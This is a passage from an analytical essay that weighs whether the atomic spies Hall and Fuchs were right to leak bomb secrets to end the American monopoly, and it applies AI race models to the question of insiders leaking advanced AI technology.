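An interviewer at ScheerPost asked Lindorff whether an attack had been likely or only theoretically possible. He replied that the United States would not have spent so much on bombs and bombers if it had not meant to use them. But countries often pay for weapons they hope never to use. Another explanation for the spending is that the Americans wanted to offset the Soviet army, and bombs were cheaper than matching it with soldiers.

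The dates are also a problem. The 1954 date for A-Day closely matches a warning in NSC 68, a government study of April 1950, that Moscow could be ready for a surprise nuclear attack on America within four or five years. If the date comes from that assessment, officials believed that the opportunity to attack would remain open for years after the Soviet test. The American stockpile passed 400 bombs in 1951, ahead of the schedule that Lindorff cites, and reached 841 in 1952. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only three bombs at the end of 1949, and Holloway says that its arsenal grew very slowly. If Truman had only been waiting for 400 bombs, he could have attacked in 1951, but he did not. Lindorff could reply that even a few Soviet bombs were enough to deter him. That may be right, but then the 400 bombs and the 1954 date no longer explain American behaviour.

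Lindorff's critics overstate their case too. The Bulwark's *A Misleading New Portrait of an Atomic Spy*, a hostile review of the documentary about Hall that Lindorff co-produced, calls the idea of an American attack "more than ridiculous". The reviewer says that the United States had a hundred deliverable atomic bombs during the Berlin blockade and never considered using them against the Soviet Union. The official stockpile figure for 1948 is half that, though Gartner's is 110. The United States also did consider using the bomb. In September 1948, during the blockade, Truman endorsed NSC 30, a policy paper which concluded that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons if its security required it. The reviewer also points out that the B-29s in Europe could not carry atomic bombs, which weakens his argument by suggesting that the United States held back partly because it was not ready.

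The documents show that the United States had plans for a nuclear war and was willing to use the bomb if war came, but not that any president intended to start one. Military staffs write many war plans that nobody ever uses. Better evidence would be a decision by Truman to attack, or preparations that made sense only before an attack, such as moving bombs to the British bases. Holloway says that Truman first sent nuclear weapons abroad after 1945 in April 1951, when they went to the Pacific island of Guam for about three months. This suggests that the government was not getting ready to attack, but it does not settle the matter, because bombers could have carried weapons to Britain at short notice.

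Lindorff ended his book with a story from Gusterson (2023), an anthropologist who interviewed an elderly Russian weapons designer in Moscow in the 1990s. The designer had watched the 1949 test and said that afterwards "I felt at last I could sleep again after four years". The story is good evidence that people in the Soviet Union feared an American attack. It can't show whether they were right, but a monopoly that causes years of such fear does harm even if its holder never attacks.

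### Four quiet years

Hall and Fuchs could only prevent the years of American monopoly that would have followed August 1949 if they had kept quiet. The yearly risk *m* in their argument is therefore the risk in those years, and the record of 1945 to 1949 is only indirect evidence about it.

The record is also short. If the yearly risk of an American attack had been 10 per cent, the chance of four years without one would still have been 66 per cent. At a yearly risk of 20 per cent it would have been 41 per cent, and even at 50 per cent about 6 per cent. The absence of an attack therefore rules out only very high estimates of the risk. The documents are more informative. They show that Truman heard the case for preventive war and rejected it, and that the Air Force chief dismissed a general for making it in public, so a deliberate attack under Truman looks quite unlikely. A war that grew out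 of a crisis like Berlin was probably the greater danger, since NSC 30 had prepared the government to use the bomb in a war.

A longer monopoly would have been a harder test of American restraint. By 1952 the United States had about five times as many bombs as in 1949, and it was fighting in Korea. Holloway describes Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, as more willing to contemplate using the bomb. That March, Eisenhower told his advisers that the taboo on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". He did not use them, but the Soviet Union had its own by then, so nobody knows what he would have done with a monopoly.

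The first premise is therefore plausible as a warning, but weaker as a description of what the United States was about to do in 1949. Its strength in other cases depends on whether the monopolist faces the obstacles the Americans did. They began with a handful of bombs, needed another country's airfields, and faced an army that could retaliate against their allies. Some people expect that whoever holds advanced AI could multiply it quickly and use it from home. With a monopoly on such a technology, much more might depend on the character of whoever was in charge.

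## Second premise: a leak ends the monopoly sooner

Nobody can know for certain when the Soviet Union would have had its bomb without the spies of the 1940s. Estimates of how much time the spies saved range from under a year to about two years, and most of the people who gave a figure did not explain how they reached it.

A leak ends a monopoly sooner only if it shortens the step that holds the recipient back. Suppose a bomb needs a design and some plutonium, and separate teams work on both at once. If the recipient's own design would be ready in 1948 and the plutonium in 1949, a spy who delivers a finished design in 1945 saves three years of design work, but the bomb still arrives in 1949. If the recipient's own design would have taken until 1951, the same delivery brings the bomb forward by two years. The size of a leak therefore doesn't show how much time it saved. Ord's *Lessons from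 the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) reports that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet bomb project, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of intelligence came to about 3,000 pages. To estimate how much time those pages saved, we would need to know which step was holding the project back and whether they shortened it.

### What the spies supplied

The leaks first gave Moscow confidence that a bomb would work. In the autumn of 1941 a spy in London sent it the findings of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that July that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with them for about a year. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran Stalin's police and intelligence services, suspected a trap because the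 material was too good. Stalin ordered a research project only in September 1942. When Kurchatov read the British findings that autumn, he reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

Ord explains that a government hesitates when it does not know whether a bomb will take years or decades, because it may spend a fortune and get nothing. Hiroshima removed that uncertainty for everyone. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only about 400 more people, and Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about a thousand people or fewer that year. The crash programme began in August, after the Americans had publicly shown that the bomb worked. The early leak therefore gave Moscow about three years of laboratory research, which advanced its project much less than three years of a crash programme would have.

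The spies also told Moscow which methods worked, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave this a lot of weight in 1951. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and Fuchs knew which process proved best. But according to Holloway, the Soviet Union tried every path anyway and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Fuchs's information about enrichment may have saved money, but it can't have hastened the bomb tested in 1949, which used plutonium. The more useful tip came in March 1943, when, according to Ord, Soviet intelligence learned that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb.

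Moscow also got a design the Americans had tested. Yulii Khariton, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly. Fuchs had warned of a difficulty with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not yet have discovered, because they had no plutonium to study.

Kurchatov thought the intelligence was valuable. In a letter to a Soviet official, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he wrote that it let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". His opinion is more credible than most because he had read the material and was not writing for the public.

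### What no document could supply

Georgii Flerov, the physicist who wrote to warn Stalin in 1942, discussed the spies with a biographer of Fuchs in 1989. According to the biographer's account in Salon, Flerov said that Soviet scientists still had to make the reactors, plutonium and conventional explosives themselves.

That took more than 600,000 people in 1951, according to official figures Holloway cites. About half of them prospected for uranium or mined it, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants. Moscow still needed the ore and the labour after the spies had told it what to build.

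They also could not supply much practical skill. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which someone can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult material. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that bomb designers depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that if they all stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the weapons, and anyone who started again would have to reinvent some of the work as well as copy it.

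The American physicists had also underestimated the engineering. According to The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems.

Soviet secrecy made the documents even less useful. Kurchatov could not tell his scientists where his information came from, so he kept some of it in a desk drawer and steered their work. Many of them believed another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and they admired Kurchatov's intuition.

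Lecture notes by the historian David Kaiser point out that every country to build an atomic bomb has taken longer than the United States did. He sees this as a sign that texts cannot deliver either industry or tacit knowledge. The British case complicates the point about tacit knowledge. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, Fuchs among them, and it still tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Experienced people were apparently not enough without a government willing to spend as Stalin did. (He told Kurchatov in January 1946 to work "on a Russian scale".)

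A.Q. Khan's network sold machines and expertise as well as drawings, a combination that Kaiser's notes call the most dangerous for proliferation. Libya still had no bomb when it gave up its programme six years after ordering from the network. A leak saves the most time when the recipient already has everything else it needs, or when the insider can pass on something that works as it is, such as an AI model's weights.

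### The estimates side by side

An article on the Russian online library Libmonster gives the lowest figure, reporting that many competent scientists put the gain at a year at most.

| Who gave the estimate | Time saved | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | The secrets were worth as much to the Soviet project as they would have been to the American one |
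| Flerov, 1989 | One or two years at most | Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the materials |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1994 | About two years | No method given; the figure covers all the spies together |
| Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, cited by Ord | Two years | Without spies, Moscow would have learned about plutonium in August 1945, not March 1943 |
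| Libmonster article | A year at most | Fuchs's information only steered scientists away from wrong paths |

The committee reasoned by analogy with the American project, which it said would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what Russia knew by the end of 1945. But the Americans had plenty of uranium and the largest industry in the world, so missing knowledge was more likely to be what held them back. The committee was also estimating the progress of the whole Soviet programme, including enrichment and the capacity to fight an atomic war, rather than the date of the first bomb. And it counted Pontecorvo's knowledge of reactors, although it had no proof that he had passed on anything before he defected.

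Rhodes's estimate is easier to check. March 1943 to August 1945 is 29 months, so he assumes that most of that head start in knowledge became a head start in building the bomb. August 1945 is a sensible end point because the US government published the Smyth Report that month, an official account of the project that described how to make plutonium but left out implosion. From then on, any government could read much of what the spies had revealed about reactors. But the Soviet project was tiny during those months, so it seems generous to assume that it used the time so well.

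The Federation of American Scientists attributed its figure only to "some estimates", so the figure may repeat one of the others and cannot count as independent support for them.

Flerov had a reason to give a low number. He thought the security services were claiming too much credit for the bomb, and he wanted recognition for his colleagues. He still allowed for two years, which is some evidence against a very small figure. But he had never seen any of the intelligence, so he was guessing too.

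In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov also reject the claim that spies, not physicists, were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. In a lecture reported in *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they pointed to the nuclear research that Soviet physicists had done before 1941. They were right about the physicists, but even a project with excellent scientists can gain a year from someone else's design, and Khariton admitted to copying one. The importance of espionage has been exaggerated too, and Kaiser warns that most claims for it come from former KGB agents.

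According to a dissertation by Houghton, American officials agreed that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Someone who took that as the date the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies would credit the spies with saving nearly four years. But the forecast could have been wrong for other reasons, such as the common Western belief, described in The New York Review of Books, that Soviet science was backward. Although Americans thought the bomb had come remarkably early, it was about two years later than Kurchatov's first target of 1947.

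### Was uranium the bottleneck?

Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium. It had a few undeveloped deposits in Central Asia, and a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not produce much. It needed uranium to run a reactor, and a reactor to make plutonium. If the lack of uranium was what held the project back, the tip about plutonium in 1943 was of little immediate use, and the design that Fuchs sent in 1945 could not be turned into a bomb until there was plutonium for it.

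Soviet physicists solved part of the problem themselves. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague searched occupied Germany and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. If he was right, this one search saved as much time as all the spies together did by the low estimates. Meanwhile, the Americans removed a thousand tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone, which delayed the Soviet effort to obtain uranium while the spies were speeding up another part of the project.

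The uranium argument holds for the first year or two after the war but is weaker after 1946, when Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany. The next serious delay was at the reactor that made plutonium for the bomb. Holloway says the reactor had to close for a year, and a history text on the website Weapons and Warfare attributes an 18-month delay in the test to reactor problems. So plutonium was probably the last part of the bomb to be ready, after the design.

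The next question is whether Soviet designers could have produced their own design in the meantime. Los Alamos opened in March 1943 and tested a plutonium bomb 28 months later. The Soviet government set up its equivalent laboratory in the spring of 1946 and tested its own bomb about 40 months later. Its designers could therefore have taken 12 months longer than Los Alamos without delaying the bomb. Taking twice as long as Los Alamos, or 56 months, would have delayed it by 16 months, and taking 64 months would have delayed it by two years.

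This calculation is crude because it assumes that plutonium would have arrived on the same date without the spies, who had also helped with reactors. But it shows that the usual estimates of one to two years saved are reasonable only if Soviet designers working alone would have been roughly half as fast as the Americans. That is believable, because they had fewer resources and no plutonium to experiment on until late in the project. If they had been nearly as fast as Los Alamos, the stolen design would have saved no time.

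Two years is probably close to the upper limit. A bomb made from enriched uranium can use a much simpler design, and Holloway thinks the Soviet Union would have tested one first if it had had the material. It began producing that material in 1951. So even if its scientists had failed completely with plutonium, they might have had a uranium bomb two or three years after the actual test. (Fuchs's help with enrichment makes this limit less firm, since without it the uranium might have come later.)

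### A fifth to a third of the monopoly

The spies left most of the American monopoly intact under each estimate of the time they saved. It lasted 49 months. If they saved 12 months, it would otherwise have lasted 61, so they shortened it by about a fifth. If they saved 24 months, it would have lasted 73, and they shortened it by a third. The committee's figure of 18 months gives a reduction of 27 per cent. If the uranium and reactor delays offset most of the benefit and only six months remained, the reduction is 11 per cent.

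These figures are for all the spies together. The time one insider saved depends on what would have happened if only that person had kept quiet. Without Hall, Moscow would still have had the plutonium bomb's design from Fuchs, so Hall may have barely changed the date. His reports did help Soviet scientists trust Fuchs's, which could have been important under a man as suspicious as Beria, but the scientists would also have tested the ideas themselves.

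Hall could not have worked this out in 1944. He didn't know about Fuchs, and he had no way of knowing that Moscow was short of uranium. Insiders usually understand their own side's technology much better than the rival's difficulties, and the time a leak saves depends on those difficulties.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Americans responded to the Soviet bomb by trying to build a stronger one, which the estimates so far have not taken into account. This was the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. American scientists had studied the idea during the war. In the autumn of 1949, after the Soviet test, officials and scientists argued over whether to develop the weapon, according to Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

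Fuchs dictated his confession four days before Truman's announcement, and the British arrested him in February. Investigators had suspected him since the previous summer, so some officials may have had him in mind during the debate, but the Soviet test is a much better explanation for the decision. His exposure probably mattered more afterwards, as a reason to hurry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990) describes a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946. Fuchs attended, so the Americans now had to assume that Moscow knew what their experts had been thinking.

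The United States might have built the hydrogen bomb anyway. The Federation of American Scientists puts much of the blame on Teller, who insisted on it at first for intellectual reasons and only later for geopolitical ones. On that view, the Soviet atomic test gave him a winning argument for something he already wanted. But if the test prompted the decision in January 1950, then spies who brought the test forward by a year or two, and so shortened the atomic monopoly, probably also hastened the development of a more destructive weapon.

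They did not prevent a second monopoly either. The United States set off its first fusion explosion in 1952. Ord dates the Soviet one to 1953, but notes that most of that bomb's power came from fission and that the first "true" Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955. That monopoly therefore lasted about one year or about three, depending on which Soviet test counts.

The Soviet Union also fell further behind in atomic bombs between 1949 and 1952, because the American stockpile grew much faster than its own. The Soviet test in August 1949 was only one cause of the American build-up. American production was already rising before the test, and the Korean War began in 1950.

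Fuchs's arrest also led the United States, Britain and Canada to suspend their talks on atomic cooperation, a result that an opponent of monopoly would not have wanted. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, says that the case did not change the fundamentals of that cooperation, which American reluctance to share had already strained. But if the suspension affected Britain's work on its own bomb at all, it can only have slowed it.

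## Third premise: two armed rivals are safer than one

Political scientists disagree about whether two rivals are less likely to fight when they are equally strong or when one is far ahead. An insider who leaks a weapon to prevent a monopoly assumes that equal strength is safer. The leaker's argument holds only if the yearly risk of catastrophe with two holders, *d*, is lower than the yearly risk under a monopoly, *m*.

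### Waltz, Organski and Sagan

Kenneth Waltz was the best-known defender of the view that nuclear rivals keep each other peaceful. His general theory was that states arm or form alliances against whichever of them is strongest, because no higher authority will protect them. In 1981 he argued that nuclear weapons make this balancing much safer. He reasoned that leaders often misjudge how a conventional war will go, but nobody can miss how destructive a nuclear war would be. He also thought a state could deter an enemy with a larger arsenal if enough of its own weapons would survive an attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities in return, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Waltz therefore expected the slow spread of nuclear weapons to make war rarer, though he thought a rapid spread would be dangerous.

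A country's first bomb does not give it a second-strike capability. For a time, a new nuclear power alarms its enemy but cannot yet deter an attack, and some American officers called for an attack on the Soviet Union in 1950. The Soviets would have gone through this period without the spies too, only later. If the spies saved Moscow one to two years, the first Soviet test would otherwise have come when the Americans had about 300 bombs, or more than 400, instead of 170. So if Washington was ever tempted to strike, the spies brought that moment forward to a time when it was less able to, which is a real point in favour of leaking early.

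A.F.K. Organski, another American political scientist, argued in 1958 that equality between rivals makes war more likely. When one power is well ahead, the weaker side cannot hope to win a war and the stronger side has no need to start one. War becomes likely when a challenger that resents the existing order has nearly caught up. Organski saw power as coming mainly from population, industry and political organisation, so one leaked weapon would not bring about the shift in power he described. In 1949, for example, the Soviet economy was still much smaller than the American one. His theory would apply better to a technology that let whoever had it quickly outgrow everyone else.

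Waltz and Organski disagree mostly about how much damage a war between equals would do. Organski's challenger fights because it might win with bearable losses, and a second-strike capability removes that hope. If a technology instead let the quicker side disarm the other, both would have a reason to move first, and equality would be as dangerous as Organski thought.

Scott Sagan replied to Waltz that armed forces control nuclear weapons and do not behave like the careful states in Waltz's theory. For deterrence to work, a country must not attack while its rival is still weak, both sides must build forces that can survive an attack, and neither may use a weapon by accident. Sagan thought military organisations were bad at meeting all three conditions, because they follow routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. In one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis of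 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. His alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them.

Governments sometimes accept such risks knowingly. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by the political scientists Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, notes that President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew this made it easier for "something foolish down the chain of command" to start a nuclear war.

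Waltz answered that small arsenals are easier to look after and that fear makes their owners careful. He could also point out that no accident has yet led to a nuclear war. Sagan's argument also counts against monopolies, since a single holder can drop a bomb by mistake. But a false warning of nuclear attack can start a war only if somebody else has nuclear weapons, so this part of the risk belongs only to *d*.

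### Korea

Judge Irving Kaufman and President Eisenhower both rejected this premise in the Rosenberg case. North Korea had invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. When Kaufman sentenced the Rosenbergs to death in April 1951, he told them that giving Moscow the bomb had "already caused, in my opinion, the Communist aggression in Korea", and he put the casualties at more than 50,000. Eisenhower refused them clemency in 1953 on similar grounds, saying they had increased "the chances of atomic war". Berlinski quotes both statements at length in *A Reactor in Every Kitchen*.

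Kaufman could not have known what Stalin was thinking. Historians have had a much better idea since the 1990s, when Russia released many Soviet records. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had been asking for permission to attack South Korea since March 1949. The leadership in Moscow turned him down on 24 September 1949, less than four weeks after the Soviet test. Stalin told Kim in January 1950 that he was ready to help, and the two men discussed the plan in Moscow that spring.

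The fullest record of those talks is a summary by the Soviet Communist Party's international department. According to the summary, Stalin told Kim that the international situation had changed enough to allow a more active policy. The communists had won the civil war in China, so China could spare troops for Korea, and the Americans had not dared to fight the new Chinese government. China had also become a Soviet ally that February. Stalin said the mood in the United States was against intervening and that the Soviet bomb reinforced it. He warned Kim not to expect Soviet soldiers and told him to get Mao Zedong's agreement first.

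Historians give several other causes. Kim wanted to unify Korea under his own rule and was confident of a quick victory. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from the South in mid-1949. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, described an American defence line in the Pacific that excluded South Korea.

Stalin's refusal in September 1949 is the best evidence against Kaufman. He had already tested a bomb by then, so the bomb alone was not enough to make him agree. Over the next few months, it was mainly the situation in China and his reading of American intentions that changed. He may have wanted more than one or two bombs before taking a risk, but his refusal to send Soviet soldiers suggests that he did not trust his small arsenal to keep away the Americans, who intervened within days of the invasion.

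Still, Stalin mentioned the bomb himself, and the dates make it hard to clear the spies completely. If they saved Moscow more than about seven months, Stalin would not have had a bomb without them when he talked to Kim. Most estimates of the time saved are a year or more. The leak therefore probably removed one reason for caution, and the early Soviet bomb seems to have been a contributing cause of the war, but not the main one. Kaufman's charge is even weaker against the Rosenbergs, whom he was sentencing, because Moscow had learned far more from Fuchs.

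A leaker could reply that the United States did not use atomic weapons in Korea or against China during the war. Hall was willing to take some credit for that. The Soviet bomb may have contributed, but American leaders had other reasons to hold back, including their allies' alarm and the wish to keep their bombs for a war in Europe.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Several political scientists have compared how often every pair of states fought in each year, depending on whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, while disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. The leaker's argument depends on almost exactly this pattern.

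The result did not hold up for long. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) noted that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using what they considered better methods, they found no significant difference. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars, which also removes the leaker's evidence that a monopoly makes war more likely. Bell and Miller (2013) explained on a London School of Economics blog that the 2.7 million figure came from a computational error. Rare events can cause a related problem. If a group in the data has had no wars, the usual statistical method has no finite answer, and the figure at which the computer stops means very little.

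Bell and Miller also pointed out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other. Most of them are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway.

Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's data. He found little support for the idea that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive, but nuclear states were less often the target of military disputes. This supports the leaker's case a little. If the pattern holds for new nuclear states, a country that receives the bomb becomes safer from attack, which is what Hall wanted for the Soviet Union.

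Even if two nuclear states avoid a major war, they may fight more small ones, because a limited war looks less risky when both sides are sure that nobody will start a nuclear war. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Rauchhaus found support for it, but Bell and Miller found almost none. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think the studies disagree because they left out indirect conflict. When they added a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. The Korean War looks like an early example, since Moscow armed one side while Americans fought for the other. But the countries that built nuclear weapons were often already ambitious powers, which tend to interfere in other countries' wars with or without the bomb.

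There may even be a trade-off between preventing conventional war and preventing nuclear war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because both sides fear that a small war could turn nuclear. A leaker could hardly welcome a peace that depends on the risk of a nuclear first strike.

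All these studies depend on a small number of cases. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counted 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, and 25 of them had no conflict at all. One of those pairs is Britain and France, and few people would credit nuclear weapons alone for their peace. Most of the more than 13,000 non-nuclear pairs in the comparison group also had no reason to fight. Bailo and Goldsmith instead examined three hostile pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined data from other pairs to estimate how much conflict to expect without nuclear weapons on both sides. Only one of the three had more conflict than expected.

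Two nuclear states have never fought a nuclear war, so this evidence doesn't measure the risk of one. The five nuclear pairs with the most conflict in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, including the United States and Russia, total only 193 years of armed rivalry. Even if each pair had run a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war a year, there would have been a 14 per cent chance of no nuclear war in those 193 years. Over fifty years, the same annual risk gives a single pair about a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war. The record is too short to tell whether *d* is that high or close to zero, just as four years of American monopoly were too short to measure *m*.

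### When haste is the danger

Some technologies are dangerous to build as well as to use. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them worried until the Trinity test. They went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

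*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this problem into a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses its level of precaution, *p*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *p*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

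Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the front-runner is ahead of the runner-up by *L*. (This lead is a gap in capability, not a length of time. A lead of 1 is worth as much as all the speed a team could gain by abandoning its precautions.) To draw level, the runner-up has to cut its own precautions to *p* − *L*. If it wins that way, it can expect a payoff of *p* − *L*. If it lets the front-runner win, it can expect *p*(1 − *e*). It will therefore stay out of the race as long as

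*p* − *L* ≤ *p*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *p* ≤ *L*/*e*.

So the front-runner can take precautions up to *L*/*e* without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. In equilibrium it takes precautions of exactly *L*/*e*, or full precautions if *L*/*e* is more than 1. In the first case, the risk of disaster is 1 − *L*/*e*.

Now suppose that enmity is 0.8 and a leak halves the lead:

| Lead before the leak | Lead after the leak | Risk of disaster before | Risk of disaster after |
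|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% |

If a leak halves a very long lead, the front-runner can still take every precaution. If it halves a moderate lead, the risk more than doubles. In a race that is already close, the risk is high before the leak and rises somewhat after it.

These figures assume that the front-runner knows about the leak, but Hall's leak was secret. If the front-runner in the middle row does not find out, it keeps its precautions at 0.75 while its real lead is only 0.3. A rival that can see this will overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.45, which makes the risk of disaster about 55 per cent. A secret leak is therefore slightly less risky than an open one, but the rival builds the AI.

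A public leak could also add teams. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, their formula gives an average risk of 42 per cent with two teams and 53 per cent with three. Some newcomers may also be less careful than the model assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

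In this model, the risk rises as the teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same settings, it is 42 per cent if everyone's capability is public, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows any. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this pattern depends on how much luck there is in research. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, so everyone takes more care. Public information then becomes safer than private information, because a state that can see it is far behind gives up, while one that doesn't know may rush.

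Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. An exaggerated rumour of a leak could similarly make a front-runner hurry even if it had lost nothing.

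Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a case in which a leak would help. In their model, two states learn over time, and each can deploy a risky version of the technology now or wait for a safer one. A hostile laggard that is not very far behind deploys the risky version, because that is its only chance of winning. Once it has caught up, the shared risk falls. They compare this to a foot race in which runners who are level have less reason to cheat and those who are far behind give up. The danger comes from a runner who could still win by cutting a corner. A leak that brings a hostile and capable rival level with the leader could therefore reduce the risk, but a smaller leak to a hopeless rival could bring it just close enough to gamble. An insider rarely knows which effect a leak will have.

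A front-runner can also use its lead to bargain. *IAEA Solution* (2022) describes agreements in which the leading state shares some technology and the laggard holds back from the most dangerous kinds in return. Such agreements sometimes work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A leaker gives the technology away without getting any promise of restraint, and may close the gap that made a bargain possible.

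Some experimental evidence suggests that close competition makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk that was capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all led people to choose the unsafe option, and that their general taste for risk did not fully explain their choices. However, participants' unsafe choices put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. The behaviour of participants playing for small stakes is also a poor guide to how governments would act.

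Shared danger can discourage racing if it is high enough. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms can both suffer the same disaster. They race forever when the risk is low but cannot go on racing when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to agree on a slower pace, so a secret transfer could undermine restraint even when both rivals want to slow down.

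### Accidents or misuse

A leaker could object that these models count only one kind of catastrophe. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the outcome is good if the winner's AI works. Hall feared what would happen once only one power had a weapon that worked.

To include misuse, let *u* be the probability that a power with a working monopoly would use it to do something as bad as the accident. In the middle row of the table, the chance of a good outcome without the leak is then 0.75 × (1 − *u*). With the leak, it is at most 0.375, even if having a rival prevents all misuse, so the leak is worthwhile only if *u* is above 50 per cent. The same threshold applies at any level of enmity and for any lead short enough to limit the front-runner's precautions, because halving the lead always halves *p*. A leak that cut the lead by a fifth would be worthwhile only if *u* were above 20 per cent.

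This calculation favors the leaker by assuming that a rival prevents all misuse. It is less favorable in that the model has only one winner, and two powers never hold the technology at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to that situation in a version where the loser's precautions also matter, as they would if both states carried out dangerous tests. The race is riskier in this version because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and the loser is usually the less careful of the two.

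If the front-runner's lead is very long, or if precautions hardly slow anyone down, the leak adds no accidents, and even a small chance that the front-runner would misuse a monopoly can justify it. The case for leaking therefore depends on whether the front-runner needs its lead to be careful. For the atomic bomb, it mostly did not. The only known way that building the bomb could have destroyed the world was the one Teller feared, igniting the atmosphere, and the physicists had dealt with that risk as well as they could before the test. Hall's leak therefore has to be judged mainly by its effect on deterrence, and the evidence on that is thin but does not count against him.

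Nick Bostrom described the same conflict in AI in a 2017 article on openness. He argued that publishing AI research and code would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the technology, but would also leave competitors closer together. Only a developer with a long lead could pause or accept a slower system for the sake of safety without being overtaken. He thought it much safer to be open about safety methods than about capabilities. An insider who fears that AI developers will lose control of their systems should therefore want the front-runner to keep its lead, while one who expects the systems to do exactly what their owner wants has more reason to fear how the owner will use them.

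## Fourth premise: an insider may take this decision alone

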